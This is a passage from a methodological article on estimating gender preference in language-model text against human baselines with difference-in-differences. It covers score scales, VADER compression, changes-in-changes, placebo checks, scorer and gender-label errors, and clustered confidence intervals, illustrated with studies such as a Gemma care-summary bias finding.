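Even when topics match perfectly, the scale of the scores can create or hide a preference. VADER adds up a sentence's word values to get a total, x, and converts it to a score of x / √(x² + 15).

| | Men: total | Women: total | Gap in totals | Men: score | Women: score | Gap in scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human text | 1 | 2 | +1 | 0.25 | 0.46 | +0.21 |
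| Model text | 4 | 5 | +1 | 0.72 | 0.79 | +0.07 |

The model adds three points of warmth for everyone, so the DiD is zero when measured in totals. The DiD is about −0.14 when measured in scores, which would normally be read as a clear preference for men. The two results differ because the formula compresses high totals, so the first point of warmth in a sentence adds 0.25 to the score and the fifth adds only 0.07.

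The constant 15 is a default setting. According to comments in NLTK's source code for VADER, it approximates the largest value the developers expected. Replacing it with 100 would compress these totals much less and change the DiD from −0.14 to −0.02, with no change in the text.

Compression matters most when the model writes much more warmly than people, as at least some models do. In *Contrasting Linguistic Patterns in Human and LLM-Generated News Text*, the human news articles expressed more fear and disgust, and less joy, than the models' versions. When a model's scores are higher overall, the formula shrinks its gender gap. If people and the model both write more warmly about one gender, this shifts the DiD towards the other.

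An analyst can undo the compression by converting each sentence's score s back to a total of s√15 / √(1 − s²), then calculating the DiD from the totals. The conversion has to come before the averaging, because converting an average score does not give the average total.

But totals are not necessarily the better scale. Readers may well notice a first compliment more than a fifth, as VADER's formula implies. *The State of Applied Econometrics* (2016) describes the same uncertainty in economics. With two groups and two periods, it is unclear whether both groups should change by the same amount or by the same percentage. The four averages are compatible with either assumption, so the data can't show which is right.

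### When the sign reverses

Some studies count positive sentences instead of averaging scores. This avoids VADER's compression at the top of the scale but doesn't solve the underlying problem. Suppose 20% of human-written sentences about men and 30% of those about women are positive, while the model's figures are 50% and 62%. The human gap is 10 percentage points and the model's is 12, so the DiD is +2 points in favour of women.

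A common alternative is to compare odds, the share of positive sentences divided by the share of other sentences. In human text, the odds are 0.25 for men (20/80) and 0.43 for women (30/70), so the women's odds are 1.71 times the men's. In the model's text, the odds are 1.00 for men and 1.63 for women, a ratio of 1.63. By this measure, the model favours women slightly less than people do.

The two methods imply different figures for a neutral model. Half of the model's sentences about men are positive, so the share of positive sentences about women would be 60% if the model preserved the human gap in percentage points, and about 63% if it preserved the human odds ratio. The actual share is 62%, which is above the first figure and below the second. A result like this gives an analyst no good grounds for saying which gender the model favours.

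Working in percentage points can also produce impossible predictions. *Identification and Inference in Nonlinear Difference-In-Differences Models* (2002) gives an example in which the success rate falls from 80% to 20% in the comparison group and starts at 50% in the other. The same 60-point fall would take the second group to −10%. A model that writes much more positively than people could push the prediction above 100%. If 80% of its sentences about men were positive, against 20% in human text, and 50% of human sentences about women were positive, the prediction for the model's sentences about women would be 110%. Working in odds keeps predictions between 0% and 100%, but Athey and Imbens point out that the usual odds-based adjustment does not correspond directly to any account of how individual outcomes arise.

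### When the scale does not matter

Roth and Sant'Anna (2020) show in *When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?* that parallel trends holds under every order-preserving rescaling of the outcomes if and only if it holds for the whole distribution of scores, not only the average. This means that between human text and a neutral model's text, the share of sentences below any given score must change by the same number of percentage points for women and men.

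In practice, this leaves three possibilities. The first is that women's and men's scores have the same distribution within each source, which implies no human gap. The second is that the neutral model reproduces the human distribution for each gender, which implies no general change in warmth. In the third, some sentences follow a distribution that is the same for both genders but differs between sources, and the rest follow one that differs between genders but not between sources. This could happen if a neutral model rewrote only the stock phrases that people apply to everyone and left the gendered descriptions alone, which seems unlikely. In the running example, people write more warmly about women, and the model writes more warmly than people about both genders, which rules out the first two possibilities. Unless something like the third holds, the +0.05 depends on the scale.

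Roth and Sant'Anna show that, for yes-or-no outcomes, rescaling the values given to individual sentences is harmless, such as replacing 0 and 1 with 0 and 10. Their result does not cover converting averages to odds, so it does not contradict the percentages above.

Roth and Sant'Anna also provide a test. For each band of scores, the analyst takes the share of human-written sentences about women that fall in the band and adds the change in the men's share from human to model text. The sum is the share expected for women from a neutral model, on the working assumption that the model's sentences about men are neutral. A negative sum fails the test, because a share cannot be negative. The next table adds negative and neutral sentences to the previous example.

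| | Human, men | Model, men | Change for men | Human, women | Predicted, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 25% | 10% | −15 | 10% | −5% |
| Neutral | 55% | 40% | −15 | 60% | 45% |
| Positive | 20% | 50% | +30 | 30% | 60% |

People wrote so few negative sentences about women that the model could not reduce the rate by another 15 points, because that would bring it to −5%. If that figure is too far below zero to be due to chance, parallel trends cannot hold on every scale, and the analyst has to justify the chosen scale.

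Roth and Sant'Anna applied the test to American minimum wages. For 2007 to 2015, it predicted negative numbers of workers earning about $5 to $7 an hour. For 2010 to 2015, it found no significant problem. Passing the test is weak reassurance because a small sample can hide a violation.

### Matching sentences by score

Athey and Imbens devised a method, changes-in-changes, that gives equivalent results on every scale that preserves the order of the scores. It compares individual scores instead of averages. For text, it would work as follows:

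1. Take a human sentence about a woman and note its score.
2. Find where that score ranks among the human sentences about men.
3. Look up the score at the same rank among the model's sentences about men. This is the prediction for a neutral model.
4. Repeat for all the human sentences about women, average the predictions, and subtract the result from the model's actual average for women.

Suppose the VADER totals for sentences about men are 0, 1 and 2 in the human text and 3, 4 and 5 in the model's. The human sentences about women have totals of 1 and 2. For men, 1 is the middle human total, so it corresponds to the model's middle total, 4. The highest human total, 2, corresponds to the model's highest, 5. The method therefore predicts totals of 4 and 5 for the model's sentences about women. If those are the actual totals, the method finds no preference, in totals or in scores, whereas an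 ordinary DiD on the scores would be −0.07.

The method relies on the strong assumption that the mix of sentences about each gender is the same in both sources, apart from the model's general change in tone. It therefore doesn't solve the problem of topics. Like DiD, it would show a preference in the award and crime example, where the model moved women into happier stories. An analyst can apply the method within topics, and *On a Debiased and Semiparametric Efficient Changes-in-Changes Estimator* (2025) develops a version that adjusts for variables such as topic. The paper describes the underlying condition as "a general, nonlinear form of the parallel trends assumption".

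The method also has no rank to look up when some human sentences about women are warmer than any about men. VADER produces many ties, because every sentence without a listed word scores exactly zero. With tied scores, Athey and Imbens can give only a range for the answer unless they add a further assumption. They also note that the roles of the two comparisons can be swapped, with different results. An analyst could use human text to learn how women's scores differ from men's at each rank and then apply this difference to the model's sentences about men. In the small example, the swapped version gives no answer, because all the model's sentences about men score higher than any human ones.

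Changes-in-changes is therefore most useful as a check on the ordinary DiD. If the two agree, the result is probably not due to the scale.

### The same brief and separate texts

Parallel trends is also hard to defend if people and the model had different information. In *Contrasting Linguistic Patterns in Human and LLM-Generated News Text*, the models received a headline and the first three words of the article's opening paragraph, and continued from there. The journalists wrote that paragraph with access to the whole article. The researchers acknowledge the mismatch and say they would have preferred people to write from the headline alone, but that this would have cost too much.

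Giving the model less information than the journalists had does not bias the DiD if the missing information affects women and men equally. But if headlines about women tended to leave out worse news than headlines about men, the journalists' sentences about women would be gloomier for a reason the model could not know, and the DiD would show a preference for women that the model does not have. Instructions about tone can also affect the result. In *Contaminated Collaboration*, a deliberately biased prompt sharply reduced how far a model's essays presented women as taking charge, with no significant change for men. If the human writers followed an editor's style guide, the model should have the same guide.

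The two sets of texts must also be independent. Since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, some supposedly human text has come partly from language models. If 20% of the sentences in the human baseline came from the model under test, in equal proportion for women and men, the measured human gap in the running example would be 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.09, or 0.05, and the DiD would fall from 0.05 to 0.04. In general, the DiD shrinks by the contaminated share. Text from a different model could move the result in either direction.

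Memorised text also shrinks the DiD. If 20% of the model's sentences repeated human ones from its training data, the model's gap would move a fifth of the way towards the human gap, and the DiD would again fall from 0.05 to 0.04. Both problems pull the result towards zero, so they cast more doubt on a finding of no preference than on a finding of a strong one.

Text from before 2022 is almost certainly human-written, but the model has probably trained on it. Text published after the model's release can't have been memorised, but it may be contaminated with AI writing. The news study took this second approach, using New York Times articles from October 2023 to January 2024, after the release of all the models it tested. New text written by people under supervision would avoid both problems, but it would cost more to collect.

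### Checks that an analyst can run

An analyst has no earlier periods to examine but can still run a placebo check, which repeats the calculation where the true answer should be zero. The most informative check replaces the model's texts with a second collection of human texts. Any difference between the two human gaps must then come from topics, writers, the scale or chance. If the second collection has a gap of 0.07 and the first a gap of 0.04, the placebo result is +0.03, and a model's +0.05 looks much less remarkable.

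Human datasets can differ enough to change the conclusion. *Man Made Language Models?* (2025) measured how often models and people used masculine words for people in general. All the models were more biased than one human dataset but comparable to another. A researcher with only the first dataset would have concluded that the models were more biased than people, and a researcher with only the second that they were about the same. This comparison doesn't settle which human texts make the fairest baseline.

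Roth and colleagues describe two ways to use such results. If there is reason to think that the right baseline lies between the two collections, then the preference lies between the two DiDs, which here are +0.02 (0.09 − 0.07) and +0.05 (0.09 − 0.04). Alternatively, the analyst can ask how large a violation of parallel trends would have to be to explain the whole result. Here it would have to be 0.05, about 1.7 times the placebo result of 0.03. That margin is small, and allowing for chance would make it smaller.

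Another placebo keeps the model's text but divides people by something unrelated to gender, such as whether their surnames begin with A to M or N to Z. A large DiD between these groups would suggest that a few long documents dominate the averages, or that the analyst has underestimated the chance error. This split can't reveal a problem with topics, since both halves of the alphabet appear in all kinds of stories. The analyst can check for one by comparing people in arts stories with people in sports stories. If the model's shift in tone differs between them, any imbalance of women and men across those topics will affect the main result.

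A placebo result that is not statistically significant doesn't prove that the assumption holds. With few documents, a placebo estimate of +0.01 may be compatible with a true value of +0.06, which is larger than a measured DiD of +0.05. Roth and colleagues describe tests that start from the hypothesis that the violation is large and reject it only on strong evidence. For a DiD of +0.05, an analyst might require evidence that the placebo difference is below 0.02.

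The analyst can calculate the DiD on several scales, such as average scores, VADER totals, shares of positive sentences and odds. If the DiD favours the same gender on all of them, the direction of the result is reasonably secure, though its size is not. If the direction differs between scales, the analyst needs an independent reason to prefer one. For example, before calculating any gaps, the analyst could have readers rate a sample of sentences for warmth and choose the scale on which equal steps best match equal steps in their ratings.

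## Do the gender labels and sentiment scores work equally well on all four sets?

A difference-in-differences can be wrong even when parallel trends holds, because it relies on a scorer to estimate each sentence's tone and a program to identify whom the sentence describes, and both make errors. Some of these errors cancel in the subtraction, but an error that affects one of the four cells more than the others does not.

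### Which errors cancel

Let T be the true sentiment of a sentence, meaning the average rating that careful readers would give it on the scorer's scale. The measured score S is then:

S = T + g Female + m Model + k (Female × Model) + noise

g is the scorer's extra error on sentences about women, m is its extra error on the model's text, and k is a further error that arises only on the model's sentences about women. The noise averages to zero within each cell. The table applies this to the running example, with g = 0.03 and m = 0.05.

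| Cell | True average | Error | Measured average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human, male | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Human, female | 0.14 | g = 0.03 | 0.17 |
| Model, male | 0.22 | m = 0.05 | 0.27 |
| Model, female | 0.31 | g + m + k = 0.08 + k | 0.39 + k |

The measured gap is 0.07 in the human text and 0.12 + k in the model's. The error m cancels out because it raises both of the model's averages, and g cancels out because it is in both gaps. The DiD is therefore 0.05 + k. The analyst reports 0.07 if k is 0.02, and no preference if k is −0.05.

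A single misjudged word can make k nonzero. Suppose a scorer rates sentences containing "nurturing" 0.3 too high. If the word appears in 10% of the model's sentences about women and almost nowhere else, k is about 0.03.

The DiD can also be wrong because the scorer is more accurate on one source than the other. Human writers use irony and understatement, which automatic tools often miss. If the true gap is 0.10 in both sources, but the scorer detects 60% of it in human text and 90% in the model's, the measured gaps are 0.06 and 0.09, and the DiD is +0.03 instead of zero. VADER's compression of high scores is the same kind of error.

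### Care records with the gender swapped

An analyst can check whether a scorer reacts to gender itself by giving it two texts that differ only in gender. Rickman (2025) tested three scorers this way in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* before using them to compare language models.

The texts were social workers' descriptions of older people's care needs, from a local authority in London. Rickman used Meta's Llama 3 to turn each description of a woman into one of a man and the reverse, so that "Mrs Smith" became "Mr Smith" and "she" became "he". Rickman removed records that would not describe a comparable situation after the swap, such as those mentioning a mastectomy or domestic violence, and pairs whose sentences differed in length, not counting gendered words. This left 617 people's records, 361 originally about women and 256 about men.

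SiEBERT, a scorer trained on reviews and social media posts, marks each sentence as positive (1) or not (0). Regard measures how favourably a text portrays someone. Regard and a third scorer, based on a small language model called DistilBERT, both give scores between 0 and 1. The SiEBERT and Regard scores did not differ significantly between the male and female versions. The DistilBERT scores did, so Rickman dropped that scorer.

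Rickman needed scorers with no gender error because the study compared raw gaps, which include all of g. A DiD only needs g to be the same in both sources. The DistilBERT scorer might therefore have been usable in a DiD, but only if the human and model texts triggered its error equally often, which would have to be checked.

Four models then summarised both versions of every record: Llama 3, Google's Gemma, and two older models from 2019, BART and T5. With six maximum lengths, this made 48 summaries per record and 29,616 in total. Rickman analysed their scores with a mixed-effects model:

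sentiment = b0 + b1 Model + b2 Male + b3 (Model × Male) + b4 Length + record effect + error

"Model" stands for three yes-or-no variables for Gemma, Llama 3 and T5, with BART as the reference. The record effect lets each record have its own level of sentiment under each model. Every record contributed the same 48 summaries, so the usual weighting problem in regressions with such effects does not arise. The next table shows the estimated gaps, women minus men, with p-values in brackets.

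| Model | Gap on Regard | Gap on SiEBERT |
|---|---|---|
| BART | −0.0036 (0.051) | +0.0094 (0.031) |
| T5 | −0.0049 (0.007) | −0.0100 (0.019) |
| Llama 3 | −0.0021 (0.25) | −0.0055 (0.20) |
| Gemma | +0.0069 (0.0001) | +0.0420 (below 0.001) |

Gemma's text about women scored as more positive than its text about men on both scorers, while Llama 3 showed no significant difference on either. On SiEBERT, Gemma's share of positive sentences was about 4 percentage points higher for women. On Regard, the gap was less than 1% of the scale.

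The coefficient b3 is a DiD that uses BART, not human writers, as the baseline. For Gemma on SiEBERT it is 0.042 − 0.009, or about +0.033 in favour of women. For Llama 3 it is −0.0055 − 0.0094, or about −0.015, with a p-value of 0.015. An analyst with only this figure would report that Llama 3 significantly favours men, although its own gap is small enough to be due to chance and much of the difference comes from BART.

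SiEBERT and Regard also disagree about BART, and about the summaries more generally. Regard scored longer summaries as more positive, while SiEBERT scored them as more negative. Across all the summaries, the correlation between the two scorers was 0.09, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. Both passed the gender test, but so would a scorer that gave out random numbers. Their disagreement means that at least one of them is a poor measure of what most people mean by sentiment.

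### Short test sentences and other scorers

Most tests of scorers use short, artificial sentences instead of real records. In *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran several scorers on sets of such sentences. One set, the Equity Evaluation Corpus, has 8,640 sentences that each combine a person, such as "my son" or "my daughter", with an emotion. A sentiment scorer based on the language model RoBERTa rated the female versions about 0.04 higher on average, and a regard scorer rated them about 0.02 higher. These gaps come from the scorers, because the paired sentences differ only in the person.

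On another set, Winogender, the average difference in sentiment between "he" and "she" sentences was exactly zero. Its sentences are about people at work, such as an accountant and a taxpayer, and mostly lack emotional language. Sentiment scores may depend on gender mainly when a sentence also expresses emotion, or they may depend more on names and family words than on pronouns. Either way, the Winogender result is weak evidence that the scorers are unbiased on obituaries or reviews.

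If the error depends on emotion, it does not cancel when one source is more emotional than the other. Suppose a scorer adds 0.04 to emotional sentences about women and nothing to the rest. If 30% of the human sentences and 60% of the model's are emotional, the error is 0.012 in the human gap and 0.024 in the model's. k is therefore +0.012, about a quarter of the DiD in the running example.

Zhang and colleagues also compared 502 Wikipedia passages with female pronouns and 498 with male ones, all from the GAP dataset. The regard scorer rated the female passages significantly higher, which they think most likely reflects bias in the scorer. This is much weaker evidence of scorer bias than the paired sentences provide, because the passages describe different people and events, and those about women may simply be more favourable.

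Words that have nothing to do with gender can also distort sentiment scores. Zhang and colleagues found that, in pairs of sentences about social class, VADER scored the stereotyped version 0.43 lower on average, mainly because its word list treats "poor" as negative. If a model often gave women humble origins ("She grew up in a poor village"), their scores would drop even if the text described them no less warmly.

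Large language models, which many analysts now use as scorers, need the same tests. Choczyńska (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini Polish economic news headlines and changed the country, political party or gender mentioned. The scores for otherwise identical sentences differed consistently by country. Gender had a considerably smaller effect. A bias about countries can affect a gender comparison, for example if the women in the model's text come from different countries than the women in the human text.

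To reduce the geographical bias, Choczyńska had a GPT model mask references to countries and nationalities before scoring. Dhamala and colleagues masked names in the same way, and an analyst can also mask pronouns and gendered nouns after recording the gender label. *From Individuals to Interactions* (2025) reports a similar check on stories generated by models that take both images and text. Replacing names and gendered words with neutral identifiers reduced the size of the gap in a measure of warmth only from 5.21 to 4.91, and the gap kept its direction in 92% of the samples. Most of the gap therefore came from the rest of the wording.

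Masking "she" stops it from affecting the sentiment score, but doesn't correct the scorer's errors on other words. If the scorer rates "nurturing" too positively, the masked sentence "Person was nurturing" still gets too high a score.

### The writer's gender

A scorer can work better on text by women than on text by men even if it is fair to the people the text describes. Smirnov, Aroyehun and colleagues (2026) measured this bias in *Automatic Classifiers Underdetect Emotions Expressed by Men*, using 1.7 million posts from TalkLife, a social network where people write about their feelings and tag each post with a mood. They counted an error when a classifier called a post positive although its writer had chosen a negative mood, or the reverse.

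Smirnov and colleagues found that every conventional classifier they tested, including SiEBERT and VADER, had significantly higher error rates on men's posts, for both positive and negative moods. SiEBERT had passed Rickman's test, but the two results are compatible because Rickman changed the gender of the person described, while Smirnov and colleagues compared posts by male and female writers. In an exploratory part of their study, nine large language models also made more errors on men's posts.

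Some of the problem may come from the texts. In a separate dataset, people guessing the emotion expressed in short descriptions of events were wrong 27.8% of the time for male writers and 23.6% for female writers. Men may put less of their mood into words. Or readers may be worse at recognising how men express it, in which case classifiers trained on readers' labels would have the same weakness.

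A scorer that works differently on women's and men's writing can affect a DiD, because the human texts have male and female writers and the model's texts do not. For example, a scorer might record 80% of the true sentiment when the writer is a woman and 72% when the writer is a man. If every human sentence had a true sentiment of 0.25, and women wrote 70% of the sentences about women and 30% of those about men, the average score would be 0.194 for sentences about women and 0.186 for those about men. This false gap of 0.008 in the human baseline would lower the DiD by the same amount.

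The writer's gender is probably a minor concern for news or biographies. It matters more for personal posts, where the writer is usually the person described. The false gap in the same example would then be 0.02. An analyst who knows the gender of each human text's writer can check for this by calculating the human gap separately for male and female writers.

### When the gender label is wrong

Labelling errors mix the cells. Suppose that a share e of the sentences about women are labelled as male, the same share of the sentences about men are labelled as female, and there are equally many of each. If F and M are the true averages for women and men, the labelled sets have these averages:

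- labelled female: (1 − e)F + eM
- labelled male: (1 − e)M + eF

Subtracting the male average from the female average gives (1 − 2e)(F − M). An error rate of 5% shrinks the gap by a tenth, and an error rate of 50% removes it, because the labels are then no better than random guesses.

If both sources have the same error rate, both gaps shrink by the same factor, so the DiD also shrinks by that factor and keeps its sign. Unequal error rates can produce a nonzero DiD even when the true DiD is zero. For example, if the true gap is 0.10 in both sources, but the error rate is 5% in the human text and 15% in the model's, the measured gaps are 0.09 and 0.07. The DiD is then −0.02, which looks like a slight preference for men.

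Mislabelling shrinks the measured gap between the male and female averages more when there are unequal numbers of sentences about men and women. If 900 sentences are about men and 300 are about women, and 10% of each are mislabelled, the female set contains 270 sentences about women and 90 about men. A quarter of the female set is then wrong, compared with under 4% of the male set, and the gap shrinks by 29% instead of the 20% expected with equal numbers. Since men often appear more frequently than women in news and biographies, the female averages are usually more distorted.

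An analyst can estimate the error rates by having people label a random sample from each source, and divide each measured gap by its own factor. In the example with equal numbers, 0.09 / 0.90 and 0.07 / 0.70 both give 0.10, and the false preference disappears. The accuracy of the correction depends on the accuracy of the estimated error rates. If the 15% came from checking 200 sentences, its standard error is about 2.5 percentage points, and an error rate one standard error lower or higher would give a corrected gap of 0.093 or 0.108.

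The formula also works only if mislabelled sentences are typical of the gender they really describe. This is often not the case when a program has to work out whom a word refers to (coreference resolution). In one test sentence that Zhang and colleagues describe, a physician hired a secretary because "she" was overwhelmed with clients. The pronoun refers to the physician, but a program that relies on stereotypes may link it to the secretary. If it then treats the physician as male, later praise for the physician's skill is counted in the male cell. Dividing by 1 − 2e does not correct errors like these, because they move a particular kind of praise from women to men.

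Even people sometimes disagree about who a pronoun refers to. The GAP dataset is made up of passages chosen for their ambiguous pronouns. Three people labelled each passage, and all three agreed on 73% of them. The dataset's creators also noticed that passages about women sometimes contained more names, partly because Wikipedia gives both maiden and married names, and the extra names give a program more chances to make a mistake.

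Labeling gender by first name avoids relying on pronouns but introduces other errors. "Taylor" and "Jordan" can be either gender, "Andrea" is usually a woman's name in English and a man's in Italian, and name lists tend to be most accurate for the countries they came from. A model asked to invent people may stick to common, clearly gendered names, while journalists have to use people's real names. In that case, name-based labels would be more accurate for the model's text than for the journalists'.

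Lists of gendered words are easy to apply, but they show only that a text mentions a man or a woman, not which of them the sentence is mainly about. Zhang and colleagues used one on 570,152 pairs of sentences and detected a gender in 76% of them, but chose not to compare sentiment by gender for this reason.

Sentences about both a man and a woman are a particular problem because each has only one sentiment score. "She praised his courage" is complimentary about him, and perhaps about her. Counting such sentences in both the male and female cells brings the two averages closer together. If they make up 10% of each human cell and 20% of each model cell, a true gap of 0.10 in the remaining sentences becomes 0.09 in the human text and 0.08 in the model text, which gives a DiD of −0.01 instead of zero. Leaving them out avoids this but loses most sentences about couples, families and colleagues.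 A language model could instead score the tone towards each person separately, provided that the analyst tests it as carefully as any other scorer.

### What a sentiment score leaves out

Even if every label is correct and the scorer agrees perfectly with readers, two biographies can be equally positive while one praises a surgeon's bold decisions and the other praises the surgeon's kindness to patients. If a model writes the first kind about men and the second about women more often than people do, the DiD for sentiment is still zero.

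An agency score, like the one Wan and Chang used to compare human and model text, can detect this difference, so it is worth reporting alongside the sentiment score. Agency scores also contain errors. In *Contaminated Collaboration*, the classifier that identified sentences about taking charge labeled 91.7% of its test sentences correctly. If it mislabeled both kinds of sentence at the same rate, a true gap of 10 percentage points would be measured as 8.3. The test sentences came from biographies, so its accuracy on that study's student essays may have been different.

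A higher sentiment score can also be misleading, because a summary may sound more positive when it leaves out health problems. Rickman found that Gemma's summaries were more positive about women than about men, although the inputs were identical apart from gender. Gemma also used fewer words about physical health for women than for men (14,391 against 15,065) and fewer about mental health (3,351 against 3,623). It described men as "disabled" 18 times and women once. In one pair, the man's summary listed delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, while the woman's mentioned only "subsequent health complications".

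A search for 54 medical terms found only 18 cases across all four models where a summary contained a diagnosis missing from the record. Gemma therefore mostly left out women's problems rather than inventing men's. Councils allocate care by need, so a more positive summary could lead to less help. The positive gap is probably a disadvantage to women rather than a benefit, although Rickman did not measure decisions about care, and social workers also assess people in person.

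Totals can also hide differences between individual words. BART used words about mental health at similar rates for both genders, but "emotional" appeared 33 times for women and 6 times for men, while "anxious" appeared once for women and 30 times for men. Listing the words whose frequencies differ most between the four cells takes little effort and shows patterns that average sentiment scores cannot.

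### Checking a scorer before use

The aim of a check is to estimate k, the error that survives the subtraction, on the texts the analyst will actually use. A reasonable procedure is:

1. Draw a random sample of sentences from each of the four cells, and decide how large an error would be acceptable. For an expected DiD of 0.05, that might be 0.01.
2. Have people label the gender of the person described, without seeing the automatic labels. Compare the error rates for human and model text, and look at whether the mislabelled sentences are unusually positive or negative.
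3. Make a gender-swapped copy of every sentence that still makes sense after the swap, and score both versions. Calculate the average difference, female version minus male version, separately for human and model text.
4. Have people rate the original sentences for warmth, with names and pronouns masked and the source hidden. Subtract each rating from the sentence's score to get the scorer's error, and calculate the DiD of these errors.
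5. Repeat the main analysis with a scorer that works differently, such as a word list if the first scorer was a trained classifier.

If swapping gendered words raises the score by 0.03 in human text and 0.04 in model text, the scorer's sensitivity to those words contributes 0.01 to k. This estimate is precise because each sentence is compared with its own copy. If the score differences within pairs have a standard deviation of 0.10, 400 pairs from each source give a standard error of about 0.007 for the difference between sources. As with placebo checks, a nonsignificant difference does not rule out a large error.

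Only human ratings reveal misjudged words like "nurturing", but they are much less precise. If the scorer's errors on single sentences typically vary by 0.3, then 200 ratings per cell give a standard error of 0.04, nearly as large as the DiD in the running example. Reducing it to 0.01 would take 3,600 ratings per cell. A smaller budget is better spent finding the words that contribute most to the difference between the cells and asking readers about sentences that contain them.

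Adding a second scorer takes almost no extra work. *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)* (2025) rated 22 models on how little their sentiment changed with gender. Replacing its RoBERTa scorer with VADER changed the values slightly but left the ranking broadly the same. Rickman's two scorers barely correlated but still agreed about Gemma. If two scorers disagree about the sign of a DiD and there are too few ratings from step 4 to settle it, the analyst should report both results and not claim a direction.

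## How should the confidence interval and the p-value be read?

The +0.05 in the running example comes from one sample of texts, and another sample would give a somewhat different number. A confidence interval and a p-value describe how large this chance variation is likely to be. They do not cover systematic errors, such as badly matched topics or a scorer that is inaccurate on one of the four cells, and more text of the same kind does not reduce those errors.

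### From four averages to an interval

Suppose each of the four cells contains 2,000 sentences and the scores in each cell have a standard deviation of 0.40, so a typical sentence scores about 0.4 above or below its cell's average. The standard error of each cell's average is then 0.40 / √2,000, or about 0.009.

The DiD combines four of these averages. If their errors are independent, the squared standard errors add up. This is true even where the formula subtracts an average, because an error in that average affects the result just as much:

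SE = √(4 × 0.40² / 2,000) = 0.018

When the cells differ in size, the smallest one contributes most to the standard error. With only 200 human sentences about women, the standard error would be 0.032, and adding text to the other three cells could not bring it below 0.028.

The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the estimate, from 0.015 to 0.085. The DiD is 2.8 standard errors from zero, which gives a p-value of about 0.005.

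If the analyst repeated the study many times with new samples of text, about 95% of the confidence intervals would contain the true DiD, which is the value the same procedure would give with unlimited text. This does not mean that the true DiD has a 95% chance of being between 0.015 and 0.085, because that probability also depends on how plausible each value was before the study. The interval also does not show the range for individual articles, which vary much more than the average does.

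The p-value means that if the true DiD were zero, chance would produce a DiD of at least 0.05, in either direction, about 5 times in 1,000. It is not the probability that the model has no preference. Suppose an analyst tests 100 models, 90 of which have no preference, and counts a result as significant if p is below 0.05. On average, 4.5 of the 90 will be significant by chance. If the test also detects 8 of the 10 real preferences, 4.5 of the 12.5 significant results, or 36%, are false positives.

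### Sentences from the same biography

The calculation so far treats the 2,000 sentences in a cell as independent. But they might come from 200 biographies of ten sentences each, and a prizewinner's biography may be positive in tone throughout. Because of this similarity within a biography, known as clustering, a tenth sentence about the same person adds less information than a sentence about someone new. If each biography has m sentences and any two of them have correlation r, the squared standard error is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)r.

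| Correlation within a biography | Equivalent number of independent sentences per cell | Standard error | 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,000 | 0.018 | 0.015 to 0.085 | 0.005 |
| 0.1 | 1,053 | 0.025 | 0.002 to 0.098 | 0.04 |
| 0.2 | 714 | 0.030 | −0.009 to 0.109 | 0.09 |

The DiD is 0.05 in every row, but the evidence goes from strong to weak as the correlation rises to 0.2.

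Correlations of this size are realistic. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) compared standard errors on three language model tests with and without an adjustment for clustering. On maths questions that each appear in ten languages, the adjusted error was 1.88 times the unadjusted one, which implies a correlation of about 0.28. On questions about shared reading passages, it was 3.05 times as large in one test and 1.10 times in another. These tests scored correct answers rather than tone, so an analyst still has to measure the clustering in their own texts.

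The usual clustered standard error does this without estimating r. For each cell, the analyst subtracts the cell's average from every score, adds up the results within each document and squares each document's total. The standard error is the square root of the sum of these squares, divided by the number of sentences in the cell. If all ten sentences in a biography are 0.1 above average, their total is 1.0, which squared is 1.0, whereas squaring the ten deviations separately and adding them would give only 0.1. If five sentences are 0.1 above average and five are 0.1 below, the total is zero and the biography adds nothing to the standard error.

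For a fixed number of sentences, more documents are therefore better than longer ones. If every cell had 1,000 biographies of two sentences each, a correlation of 0.2 would give a p-value of about 0.01 instead of 0.09.

### Resampling and shuffling documents

The bootstrap is a way to get an interval by simulation:

1. From the 200 biographies in each cell, draw 200 at random, putting each one back before drawing the next. Some biographies will appear several times and others not at all.
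2. Calculate the DiD from the biographies drawn.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the results are the ends of the 95% interval.

Resampling single sentences instead would ignore the clustering and make the interval too narrow. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), a test of how well models propose research ideas, calculated intervals both ways. Resampling whole groups of related proposals made the intervals 11% to 27% wider for the four models reported but did not change the models' ranking.

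The bootstrap needs a reasonable number of documents. *Commutator Memory* (2026) had only three clusters per comparison and warns that the resulting intervals are too coarse for formal conclusions. Three clusters can produce only ten different combinations, however many resamples the computer draws. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for simple averages when there are many documents. It is more useful for complicated calculations such as changes-in-changes.

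A permutation test produces a p-value by shuffling labels many times and counting how often the shuffled data give a DiD at least as large as the real one. The null hypothesis is only that the two gender gaps are equal. With separate biographies, either way of shuffling assumes more than that, so the test is approximate. Shuffling the genders assumes that neither source has a gap, and shuffling the sources assumes that people and the model write equally warmly.

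Matched headlines allow a cleaner test. Swapping the human and model versions of one headline turns a DiD of +0.2 into −0.2. If the source made no difference to the gap, both signs would be equally likely, so the analyst can swap versions at random and recalculate the average DiD each time. *MuSeToM* (2026), which compared 18 models with people on questions about short stories, tested differences in accuracy with 99,999 sets of random swaps. It swapped all the results for a story together, which accounts for clustering.

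### Articles about both women and men

When an article mentions both women and men, the errors in its male and female averages are not independent. Bad news may lower both averages, and subtracting one from the other then cancels some of that effect.

Suppose 200 headlines each have one human and one model article, and every article contains ten sentences about women and ten about men, so each cell again has 2,000 sentences. To get the standard error, the analyst should calculate a DiD for each headline and divide the standard deviation of these 200 values by √200. If the correlation of 0.2 comes entirely from each article's mood, which affects sentences about women and men equally, the standard error is 0.016 and the interval is 0.019 to 0.081. This is slightly narrower than the interval would be with independent sentences, whereas the same correlation widened the interval for separate biographies.

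If articles tend to praise one person and criticise another, the moods don't cancel, and the standard error could be 0.030 or more. Calculating the standard error from the headline DiDs works in either case. The equivalent in a regression is to cluster by headline, with the human and model versions in the same cluster.

### What kinds of variation does the interval cover?

A confidence interval reflects only the variation that the analyst treats as random. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of guidance from the US standards institute, distinguishes a model's performance on a fixed set of questions from its performance on all similar questions. Intervals for performance on all similar questions are wider because they allow for the choice of questions. Two models can therefore differ significantly on the fixed set but not on all similar questions. For tone, the fixed set might be 200 particular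 headlines. Most readers want to know about news articles in general, so the interval should allow for the choice of headlines.

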